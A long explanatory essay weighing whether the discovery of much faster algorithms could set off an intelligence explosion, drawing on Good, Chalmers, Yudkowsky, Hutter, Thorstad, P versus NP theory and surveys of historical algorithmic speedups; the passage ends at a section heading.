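# Could the discovery of fast algorithms trigger an intelligence explosion? The argument and the evidence for a near-term singularity

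## The argument from fast algorithms to a singularity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, until years of AI progress take months or less. Writers loosely use "singularity" to mean the upheaval that would follow. Most accounts begin with a machine that already does research as well as people do. Another begins with a smaller event, the discovery of a much faster algorithm by a person or an AI system. The discovery makes AI cheaper or more capable, and the improved AI finds the next fast algorithm sooner.

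If a new algorithm made some important computation a thousand times faster tomorrow, what else would have to be true for this to set off runaway progress in AI?

The idea that fast algorithms could trigger an intelligence explosion stopped sounding far-fetched in November 2026, when OpenAI released AI-written answers to two old questions about the fastest possible algorithms. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the week felt the way he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity, though he hoped it would "merely" be one for people who work on hard mathematics. An intelligence explosion would require several more steps, any of which could fail.

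### How computer scientists measure speed

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for solving a class of problems, such as sorting any list of names or multiplying any two whole numbers. Computer scientists usually describe its speed by how the number of elementary steps grows with the size of the input, because the time in seconds depends on the machine. That growth, ignoring constant factors, is the algorithm's asymptotic running time.

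A naive sorting method, for example, compares every item with every other, which takes roughly n² steps for a list of n items. Merge sort, a standard method, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the sorted halves. It needs about log n rounds of merging, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. Each round takes about n steps, so the total is about n log n steps.

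| Items (n) | n² steps | n log n steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million |

On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the naive method would take about 32 years to sort a billion items, while merge sort would take 30 seconds. A new algorithm occasionally brings a gain of that size, which no new chip does, so a sudden algorithmic discovery looks like a plausible trigger for an intelligence explosion.

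Most improvements are much smaller than that one. In *We Believe A Lot, But Can Prove Little* (2011), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls a colleague named Stan who often told him that log n is bounded. This is false, but log n grows very slowly. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, and that of a trillion is about 40. When Lipton excitedly reported cutting a running time from n log n to n log log n, Stan said it had gone "from linear to n", meaning that the improvement made almost no practical difference.

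Constant factors matter too. Suppose a new sorting method takes 1,000 times n log n steps. It is slower than the naive n² method on every list shorter than about 14,000 items. If the constant were 10³⁰, the new method would be faster only on lists of more than about 10³² items, and nobody will ever have a list that long.

Lipton and his colleague Ken Regan called algorithms with this defect galactic algorithms. Lipton's *Galactic Algorithms* (2010) defines them as algorithms with wonderful asymptotic behaviour that no one ever uses to compute anything. The schoolbook method takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a galactic algorithm for the same task. It takes about n log n steps, the same improvement as in the table, but its constants are so large that it has no practical use. They hoped that refinements might one day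 make it practical for numbers with "merely" billions or trillions of digits.

Galactic algorithms do have some value because, as Lipton points out in *Galactic Algorithms*, they can lead to new methods and researchers sometimes make them practical. Robert Gallager's error-correcting codes, from 1960, needed more computation than the hardware of the day could supply, but other researchers rediscovered them in 1996 and engineers now use them widely. That 36-year gap is much longer than the five years covered by the argument for a near-term singularity.

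### Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument does not depend on the running times of algorithms.

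Irving John Good's argument makes a large assumption, because it starts with a machine that already beats people at everything. A fast algorithm only beats older algorithms at one computation. Good himself distinguished calculation from other abilities. Organism.earth quotes him as saying that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people have the advantage in imagination.

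The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in three steps in *The Singularity*. First, there will be AI of at least human level. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human (AI+). Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (AI++). The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

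Chalmers saw three ways the thesis could be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep increasing, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

He also thought that software was a bigger obstacle to human-level AI than hardware, because people had not come close to finding the right algorithms. He meant algorithms that produce intelligence at all. Finding those is different from finding a faster way to do a known computation, so his view is not clear support for the fast-algorithm argument.

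In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reframed the problem in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He asked how much ability an AI system would gain by using its existing abilities to develop better algorithms or obtain more hardware, and how much more it would gain by reinvesting that increase.

To illustrate, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. The key number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor a little at a time. While k was below 1, each pull raised the neutron level, which then settled at a new steady value. Once k passed 1, the level kept climbing.

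A one-off speedup makes research faster for a while and may lead to a few further gains before research settles at a higher level. In a self-sustaining loop, each gain leads to at least one more of the same size. The two look identical during the first round of gains.

Yudkowsky sketched three positions on where AI stands:

- With k below 1 there is a "fizzle", because most searches need exponentially more computing power for each equal step of improvement.
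- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, much as earlier technologies have.
- With k well above 1, an AI system improves its own algorithms faster than anyone can react.

He defended the last of these, partly by arguing that human evolution had produced large gains in intelligence without exponentially growing effort. He also expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. The fast-algorithm argument is therefore closer to his version than to Good's. It concerns what *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, calls a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to build the next AI.

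### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity occurs when a quantity in a model goes to infinity at a finite date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cannot have meant that anything had become infinite when he said that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

An old thought experiment about computer speed shows how a model can produce a singularity. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Because each interval is half the previous one, the model fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either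 could happen without the other.

Almost nobody expects progress to become infinitely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of these feedback loops, treats a mathematical singularity as a sign that the model will stop being accurate before the predicted date, for instance because each trip round the loop takes some minimum time. But the paper also points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's progress. So an objection to infinite growth doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

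### The fast-algorithm argument in five premises

Good's reasoning does not show that a fast algorithm would lead to an intelligence explosion within a few years. That conclusion requires an argument something like the following.

1. Large algorithmic speedups can arrive suddenly.
2. Some of them apply to the computations that AI runs on.
3. The gain makes AI better at AI research.
4. Better research yields further gains, and these do not shrink from round to round.
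5. Each round is quick enough for all this to take years, not decades.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. An intelligence explosion could still happen if a premise were false. For example, it could result from many small improvements without a sudden discovery, which would make the first premise irrelevant.

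The claim that a speedup could come suddenly is probably the easiest part of the argument to defend. Aaronson saw two questions from the 1960s resolved in one evening. But some of the results OpenAI released that evening were lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm of the relevant kind can do asymptotically better. So a sudden discovery can also limit future speedups. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, bears on how large a speedup could be, and the historical record bears on how often large ones have occurred.

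A faster algorithm speeds up AI only if it speeds up a computation that AI systems use. Training and running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), so a practical improvement in matrix multiplication would help immediately. A faster way to cut polygons into triangles would not help, nor would a galactic algorithm for multiplying matrices, which is faster only for matrices too large to use in practice. The useful evidence is therefore engineering data on how much less computation a model of fixed ability needs each year, and on whether AI companies are using any of the algorithms found in 2026.

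Suppose fast algorithms make AI run ten times faster. A company could then run ten times as many copies, or the same copies at ten times the speed, but Chalmers expressly does not count speed as intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a similar caution about recent growth models. These mostly track efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes while each AI worker remains as intelligent as before.

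More labour might be enough, depending on the field. Yudkowsky's two extreme examples were theoretical mathematics, which is limited almost entirely by thinking speed, and astronomy, where researchers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. AI research involves both kinds of work, since coming up with an idea may take only thought, but testing it may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

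Chalmers adds that an explosion requires growth in an ability that helps to create systems with more of that same ability. Programming might qualify. Skill at proving theorems could improve greatly without qualifying, and other abilities would grow only to the extent that they correlate with one that qualifies. Past predictions that one capability would bring the rest are a test of this, as are measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it.

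The argument depends most on the premise that gains do not shrink. Yudkowsky remarks that every gain is in a sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, so the premise depends on whether new gains keep turning up. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data. Growth models define exactly what the loop must achieve, and estimates of the returns to research give some idea of whether it does.

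The remaining question is how soon a singularity would come. Chalmers's "soon after" meant within decades, so even a reader he fully persuaded would have no reason yet to expect a near-term singularity, one beginning within about five years. Fermi's reactor shows how much the length of a round can matter. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and it grew that slowly only because a small share of them emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, by Yudkowsky's figures.

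AI development has its own delays. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples ranging from seconds (redesigning the software around a model) to months (improving the main phase of training) to decades (developing a new generation of chip-making machines). Even if an AI system finds a faster algorithm in an evening, human or AI engineers must still make it work on real chips and train a new model with it before the next round can begin at full strength. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from the companies' own records.

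## What theory says an extremely fast algorithm could and could not do

The most powerful fast algorithm that computer scientists have seriously considered would solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not C)" is true if B is true and A and C are false, which takes a few seconds to check. Finding such a choice can be much harder. A formula with 1,000 variables has about 10³⁰¹ possible choices, and nobody knows a method that quickly solves every formula of that size.

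An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that one can translate any problem in NP into a SAT formula that is only polynomially larger. So a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would solve every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

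The logician Kurt Gödel had asked nearly the same question 15 years earlier. His letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956) describes a machine that takes a mathematical statement and a number n and determines whether the statement has a proof n symbols long. Such a machine is easy to design if it can try every string of n symbols. Gödel wanted to know how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it grew only like kn or kn², for some constant k, machines could do all of a mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. A mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

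He thought such slow growth was entirely possible. It would mean cutting the work from N steps, one for each candidate, to about log N or (log N)², and he knew of calculations in number theory that allow savings of that size. He also wondered how hard it is to tell whether a number is prime. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena answered that question with a polynomial-time algorithm.

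### Finding proofs and programs with SAT

Suppose someone found a SAT algorithm with a small exponent and small constants. A mathematician would use it to look for a proof of a conjecture as follows.

1. Choose a length, such as 10,000 symbols, and represent each symbol by eight true-or-false variables, or 80,000 in all.
2. Write a formula stating that every line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and that the last line is the conjecture. Checking a proof is quick, so the formula stays a manageable size.
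3. Run the SAT algorithm. If the answer is no, there is no proof of that length.
4. If the answer is yes, add the condition that the first variable is true and run the algorithm again. If the answer is still yes, keep the condition. Otherwise, the variable must be false. Do the same for every other variable.

After about 80,000 runs, the variables spell out a complete proof.

A similar method finds the smallest program that reproduces a set of data within a given running time. For a chosen limit on the program's length, one writes a formula whose variables represent the bits of the program and the contents of the computer's memory at each step. The formula can be satisfied exactly when some program within both limits prints the data, with each step following correctly from the one before. One lowers the length limit if the SAT algorithm finds a solution and raises it if there is none. Starting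 from a limit of a million bits, about 20 rounds are enough to find the exact minimum. The time limit is necessary because no algorithm can always find the shortest program if programs may run for ever.

This resembles learning because a program much shorter than its data must use some pattern in them. If the data are the first million square numbers, the shortest program multiplies each number by itself, and running it a little longer gives the next square. Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) relates this to Occam's razor, interpreted as the principle that the shortest theory consistent with past data is the most likely to be correct. Training a neural network is a rougher way to find patterns. It adjusts many values a little at a time until the outputs fit the data reasonably well, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the best fit. A practical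 SAT algorithm could find the best fit directly.

Discovering such an algorithm would therefore be a sudden advance that applies to the making of AI and improves AI at mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether it would lead to a long series of further gains. Any SAT algorithm has to read the formula, which takes about n steps, so an algorithm that takes n² steps could at best be improved to take about n. Later gains would have to come from other things the algorithm helped people or AI systems find, such as better chip designs, and it could only find things for which there is a quick test of success. One can write a formula stating that a circuit adds numbers correctly, but nobody knows how to write one stating that an AI system will do good research, and finding that out takes experiments.

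### Why a proof that P = NP might change nothing

An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial. For a formula with two variables, it would need about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A person could try all four assignments in under a minute. The algorithm would need fewer steps than trying every assignment only above about 1,000 variables, where both methods would need around 10³⁰⁰ steps. An algorithm with a small exponent and a huge constant factor would be just as useless. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency, told Basu and Sabin that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

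A proof of P ≠ NP might change just as little. Such a proof would not rule out an exponential algorithm that took 2 to the power n/10,000 steps, where n is the number of variables, and that algorithm would need only about a billion steps for a formula with 300,000 variables. The proof would also be compatible with the subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT from October 2026.

P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin, though most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This is an algebraic counterpart that researchers had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. That same week, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*,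 reports that a public project had 117 AI agents working on P versus NP on 23 November. After about 20 hours, they had 457 computer-checked lemmas (small intermediate results) but no answer.

Theorists have had trouble ruling out even the practical SAT algorithm imagined above. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* that in June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised anyone tempted by P versus NP to start by proving that SAT has no n² algorithm, and added that they would fail at that too. This difficulty is only weak evidence that such an algorithm exists, since decades of work have not produced one.

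### Two algorithms that are already nearly optimal

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method, universal search, for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It runs every possible program at once, giving a program that is l bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. It checks each program's output and stops at the first correct solution. If the best program for the problem is l bits long, the search takes at most 2ˡ times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

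That factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is asymptotically as fast as any program for the job. If P = NP, universal search, which has been known since 1973, already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time whenever they exist. But if the best program is 100 bytes long, the factor is more than 10²⁴⁰.

Hutter removed the multiplying factor and extended the idea to problems whose answers are slow to check. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow but correct program, and does three things at once:

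- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs in a formal system, in search of any that show that some program always gives the correct output within a stated time limit.
- It spends 10% working out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends 80% running whichever proven program currently has the lowest time limit.

Call the input x. For every program that provably solves the problem, the total time T(x) satisfies

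T(x) ≤ 5·t(x) + d·b(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven limit on that program's running time, b(x) is the time needed to calculate the limit, and c and d are constants that depend on the program but not on x. The limit is usually easy to calculate, so on large enough inputs Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof.

Hutter used matrix multiplication as an example. In 2002 he pointed out that if a method existed for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n² log n steps, his algorithm would match it to within a factor of five. Aaronson reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had proved the best achievable exponent is 9/4, which rules out such a method. But the same reasoning applies to the method with that exponent, which OpenAI found in October 2026, so Hutter's algorithm had already been almost as fast asymptotically for 24 years.

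This made no practical difference because the constant c roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof that the search has to find. For a proof of 10,000 bits, which is less than a page of text, c is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous". So one algorithm with near-optimal asymptotic speed on a huge class of problems has not been enough to start an intelligence explosion.

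As a remedy, he suggested replacing the blind search through all proofs with a better theorem prover. AI systems that propose new algorithms and prove them correct do something similar, since they try promising ideas first. Getting better at choosing what to try would probably matter far more than another asymptotic guarantee.

Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every algorithm there is a faster one. However, an AI system could not get endless speedups by working through this series of ever faster algorithms, because no program can generate the whole series.

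### Naam's objection from complexity

Ramez Naam, who doubts in his 2026 essay that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, had earlier made a more theoretical objection, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, and designing minds may be hard in the same way.

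Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of ability. An AI system twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it has 2 units, so it can design a mind with an intelligence of about 1.4, the square root of 2. That is only 70% of its own intelligence. Naam concludes that this is not "escape velocity". Paul Baumbart, one of his readers, tested several such assumptions in a spreadsheet, and progress levelled off in almost every case where difficulty grew faster than intelligence.

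Gwern replies that an AI system could copy itself, which already gives a successor 100% as intelligent. Gwern also objects that the spreadsheet assumes a fixed amount of computation, when an AI system could acquire more. The second objection applies less to a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays the same.

Gwern's other replies concern what complexity theory leaves out. Its gloomiest results are mostly about finding exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It is very hard in general, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474% of the best possible. One planning program solved a SAT formula with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. (These results also mean that a fast algorithm for SAT would bring less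 new benefit than one might think, since many useful formulas are easy already.)

Small advantages can also have large effects. By the standard Elo rating formula, the chess program Komodo would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Programs can beat the best human players even though an exact solution to chess is far out of reach.

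These replies refute the claim that complexity theory rules out machines far more capable than people, but they don't show that progress would accelerate. Gwern thinks this hardly matters, because improvements could taper off at a level well above human intelligence and still change everything. That may be true, but reaching such a level over 30 years would not be a near-term singularity.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

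In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asks whether the explosion would be one of intelligence or only of speed. If AI researchers and everything around them ran ten times faster, they would notice nothing. If only the researchers ran faster, they could think longer about each observation and would make better decisions, but new information would arrive too slowly for them. There may be a limit to how much they could learn from a fixed amount of evidence, however long they thought about it. And if two programs always give the same outputs, it is odd to call the faster one more intelligent.

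Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, it clearly does, because a player can learn a perfect strategy. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though computing it is not feasible. Hutter thinks intelligence in the real world may also have a limit, but he doubts that people are near it.

He addresses the fast-algorithm argument most directly when he says that an intelligence explosion with fixed computing resources seems implausible "even with algorithmic improvements". This rejects a software intelligence explosion, but he gives hardly any argument for that position. Elsewhere he admits that the line between speed and intelligence is blurry. Many AI algorithms give better answers with more computing time, so speeding one up also improves its answers, at least until extra time stops helping.

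### Thorstad's critique and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified the growth they predict. He takes the hypothesis to mean that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Ordinary growth would be too slow for that, since a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

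Thorstad warns against extending such curves. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to world population, whose growth was then accelerating, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He gives five reasons for doubt. The first four are that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow everything else, and physical limits constrain growth. The fifth is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

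The chess and Go evidence is weaker than it looks because the gains are measured in Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, it is hard to say which measure is right.

Bostrom suggests that a single clever software insight could produce superintelligence in one leap. Thorstad grants that this is possible, but says that without evidence the suggestion does little more than restate the hypothesis. Chalmers's main evidence that more intelligent designers build proportionately better systems is that Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would not have. Thorstad finds this unconvincing too. One example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will hold up over many rounds.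 Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still worse at designing machines.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, gives a better reply to the point about ideas getting harder to find. Progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as AI research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before but also doubles the amount of AI labour. Each doubling then takes 25% less time than the last. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much work instead, it would take 25% longer than the last. Thorstad's argument needs something like the second case, which doesn't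 follow just from ideas getting harder to find.

The weak point in the reply is its assumption that twice as many AI workers do twice as much research. A critic in the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that running two identical AI systems in parallel is not like hiring two researchers, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered by asking readers to imagine copies of a talented researcher called Ava. The copies could work on different problems and learn different things, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for less and less talented ones. The critic accepted this for a few copies but not for a whole company of Avas, who would all share the same blind spots, and doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good. If the critic is right, a company that used a tenfold speedup to run ten times as many copies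 would get less than ten times as much research.

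## The record of algorithmic speedups since 1940

Complexity theory rules out very little about future algorithms, so the better guide to how often large speedups arrive is how often they have arrived before. For a long time the evidence consisted of a few famous cases. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, but they relied on a single kind of program. The first broad survey is by two MIT researchers, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*

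They picked 11 fields, such as cryptography and robotics, from the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science programmes. For each field they chose one textbook per decade since the 1960s. This gave them 57 textbooks, because some fields are too young to have early ones. From the problems discussed in these textbooks, they identified 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms for the same problem. For example, the family that sorts lists by comparing items has 18 algorithms, including merge sort. They then reconstructed each family's history from more than 1,137 research papers.

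A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it had a better asymptotic running time in the worst case, meaning on the least favourable input of each size. The average family has eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on the first. In total, there were 163 improvements in about 80 years, or about two a year across most of computer science.

To compare families, Sherry and Thompson worked out how many steps the first and the best algorithm would need on an input of size n, ignoring constant factors, and turned the ratio into a yearly rate:

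yearly improvement = (steps for first algorithm ÷ steps for best algorithm)^(1/t) − 1

Here t is the number of years since the first algorithm or since 1940, whichever is later. A hundredfold gain over 40 years comes to about 12% a year.

### One discovery on small and large inputs

The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the highest total, such as the most profitable run of days in a shop's record of daily profits and losses. Biologists use it to analyse genes. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that adds up every run separately, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, Grenander had a method that took n² steps and Michael Shamos had one that took n log n.

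Kadane's method, from 1982, takes only n steps. It goes through the list once and keeps track of the best total for a run ending on the current day. It adds each new day to that run, or starts a new run if the total so far is negative. For daily results of 3, −5, 4, −1 and 2, the totals are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5. The answer is the largest total, 5, which comes from the last three days.

The table gives approximate times for both methods on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

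| Days in the list | Brute force (n³) | Kadane (n) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 seconds | 0.0000001 seconds | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.000001 seconds | 1 million |
| 1 million | 32 years | 0.001 seconds | 1 trillion |
| 1 billion | 32 billion years | 1 second | 1 billion billion |

A shop with 100 days of records would save a thousandth of a second, while a geneticist with a million numbers would save 32 years.

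Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, the gain comes to 39% a year for a list of a thousand numbers, 93% for a million and 168% for a billion. These rates are misleading because the whole gain came within five years. The running time has not improved since 1982, and it can't, because any method has to read all n numbers.

### What the survey found

| Input size (n) | Median family's yearly gain | Families that improved faster than hardware |
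|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with a standard test of processor speed. An earlier draft of their survey, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the gain since 1978 at about 50,000-fold, or roughly 32% a year. The median algorithm family would overtake hardware only on inputs of about a trillion items.

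Improvement rates varied enormously around the median. Just under half the families barely improved, even on large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Problems in the fast group typically started with an algorithm that took exponential time, and then somebody found one that took polynomial time. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. A patient thief could try all 10,000 combinations of a bicycle lock with four dials, but a lock with 50 dials has 10⁵⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

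The rates for this group are so high that they mean little beyond the fact that an impossible computation became possible. For example, replacing an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes n³ gives a gain of about 10²⁹² on an input of 1,000 items, or nearly 700,000-fold a year if spread over 50 years.

The survey ignores constant factors, so many of these improvements could be galactic algorithms. To check, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found that the constants made almost no difference. They warn that constants may matter more in the families they couldn't check, such as matrix multiplication, whose asymptotically fastest algorithms are galactic.

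### Large, rare steps

A typical algorithm family stays the same for years and then improves a great deal at once, whereas processors got faster fairly smoothly for decades. For example, the obvious way to build an optimal binary search tree (a structure for looking things up quickly) took exponential time until 1971, when Donald Knuth found a method that took n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker found one that took about n log n. Nobody has since found an exact method with a better asymptotic running time.

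So the first premise of the fast-algorithm argument, that large speedups can arrive suddenly, is true. If about 15 of the survey's families went from exponential to polynomial time in 80 years, the largest speedups occurred about once every five years. A near-term singularity would need such a discovery to happen soon and for the right problem. Matrix multiplication is the most obvious candidate, but the schoolbook method already runs in polynomial time, so an exponential-to-polynomial speedup is impossible there. The best achievable exponent is 9/4, according to the OpenAI proof that Aaronson reported in November 2026. Going from n³ steps to n^(9/4) would reduce the number of steps by a factor of about a thousand for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

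Large improvements have also become less common. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries may have run out, that researchers may have moved to approximate methods, or that many algorithms were already optimal. There is good evidence for the last explanation. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of lower bounds which found that 64% of the surveyed algorithms can't be improved asymptotically.

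None of these discoveries set off a self-sustaining series of further ones. Algorithms for a problem often reached its lower bound after one or two large improvements, and a faster way to solve one problem rarely helped anybody find algorithms for others. This is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the survey covers a period when people did nearly all the research, and a discovery like Kadane's method didn't make them better at it. An AI system that ran on the algorithms it discovered would be a different case, and the survey includes none.

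### Linear programming, where one discovery did lead to others

Linear programming came closest to a chain of speedups. It means choosing the amounts of many things to make some total as large or as small as possible within fixed limits. An early example was finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. George Dantzig proposed a general method, the simplex algorithm, in the late 1940s. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, writes that the method's first serious use, on a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days.

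By the mid-1980s many specialists thought the simplex algorithm could not be improved much further. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a different algorithm that had a good polynomial bound and also worked in practice. It led to a new family of methods, called barrier methods, and revived interest in the simplex algorithm, which then also improved greatly. Bixby estimates that from 1988 to 2004 better algorithms made one leading program about 3,300 times faster, while computers became about 1,600 times faster.

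One discovery therefore led to several others, mainly because it made people work on the problem again. But Bixby reported in 2012 that the standard algorithms had seen "essentially no improvements" since 2004. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, k seems to have been below 1.

The president's advisers also drew their claim from linear programming. They cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who had written that a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel attributed a factor of 1,000 in this 43-million-fold speedup to processors and a factor of 43,000 to algorithms.

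The figure of 82 years is an estimate. Gurobi (2017), a company that sells optimisation software, gives timings for what is evidently the same model, all on one computer. The 1988 program took 29.8 days, the 1997 program 1.5 hours and the 2003 program 59.1 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, gives the 82 years. The model was an unusually favourable case, since its 43,000-fold speedup is about 13 times Bixby's average for almost the same period.

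Linear programming also shows that asymptotic running time can be a poor guide to practical speed. In 1979, five years before Karmarkar's paper, Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, a major theoretical advance. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no version of the method has performed well in practice, despite serious attempts. The usual versions of the simplex algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case, but people still use them every day.

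### Solvers for harder problems

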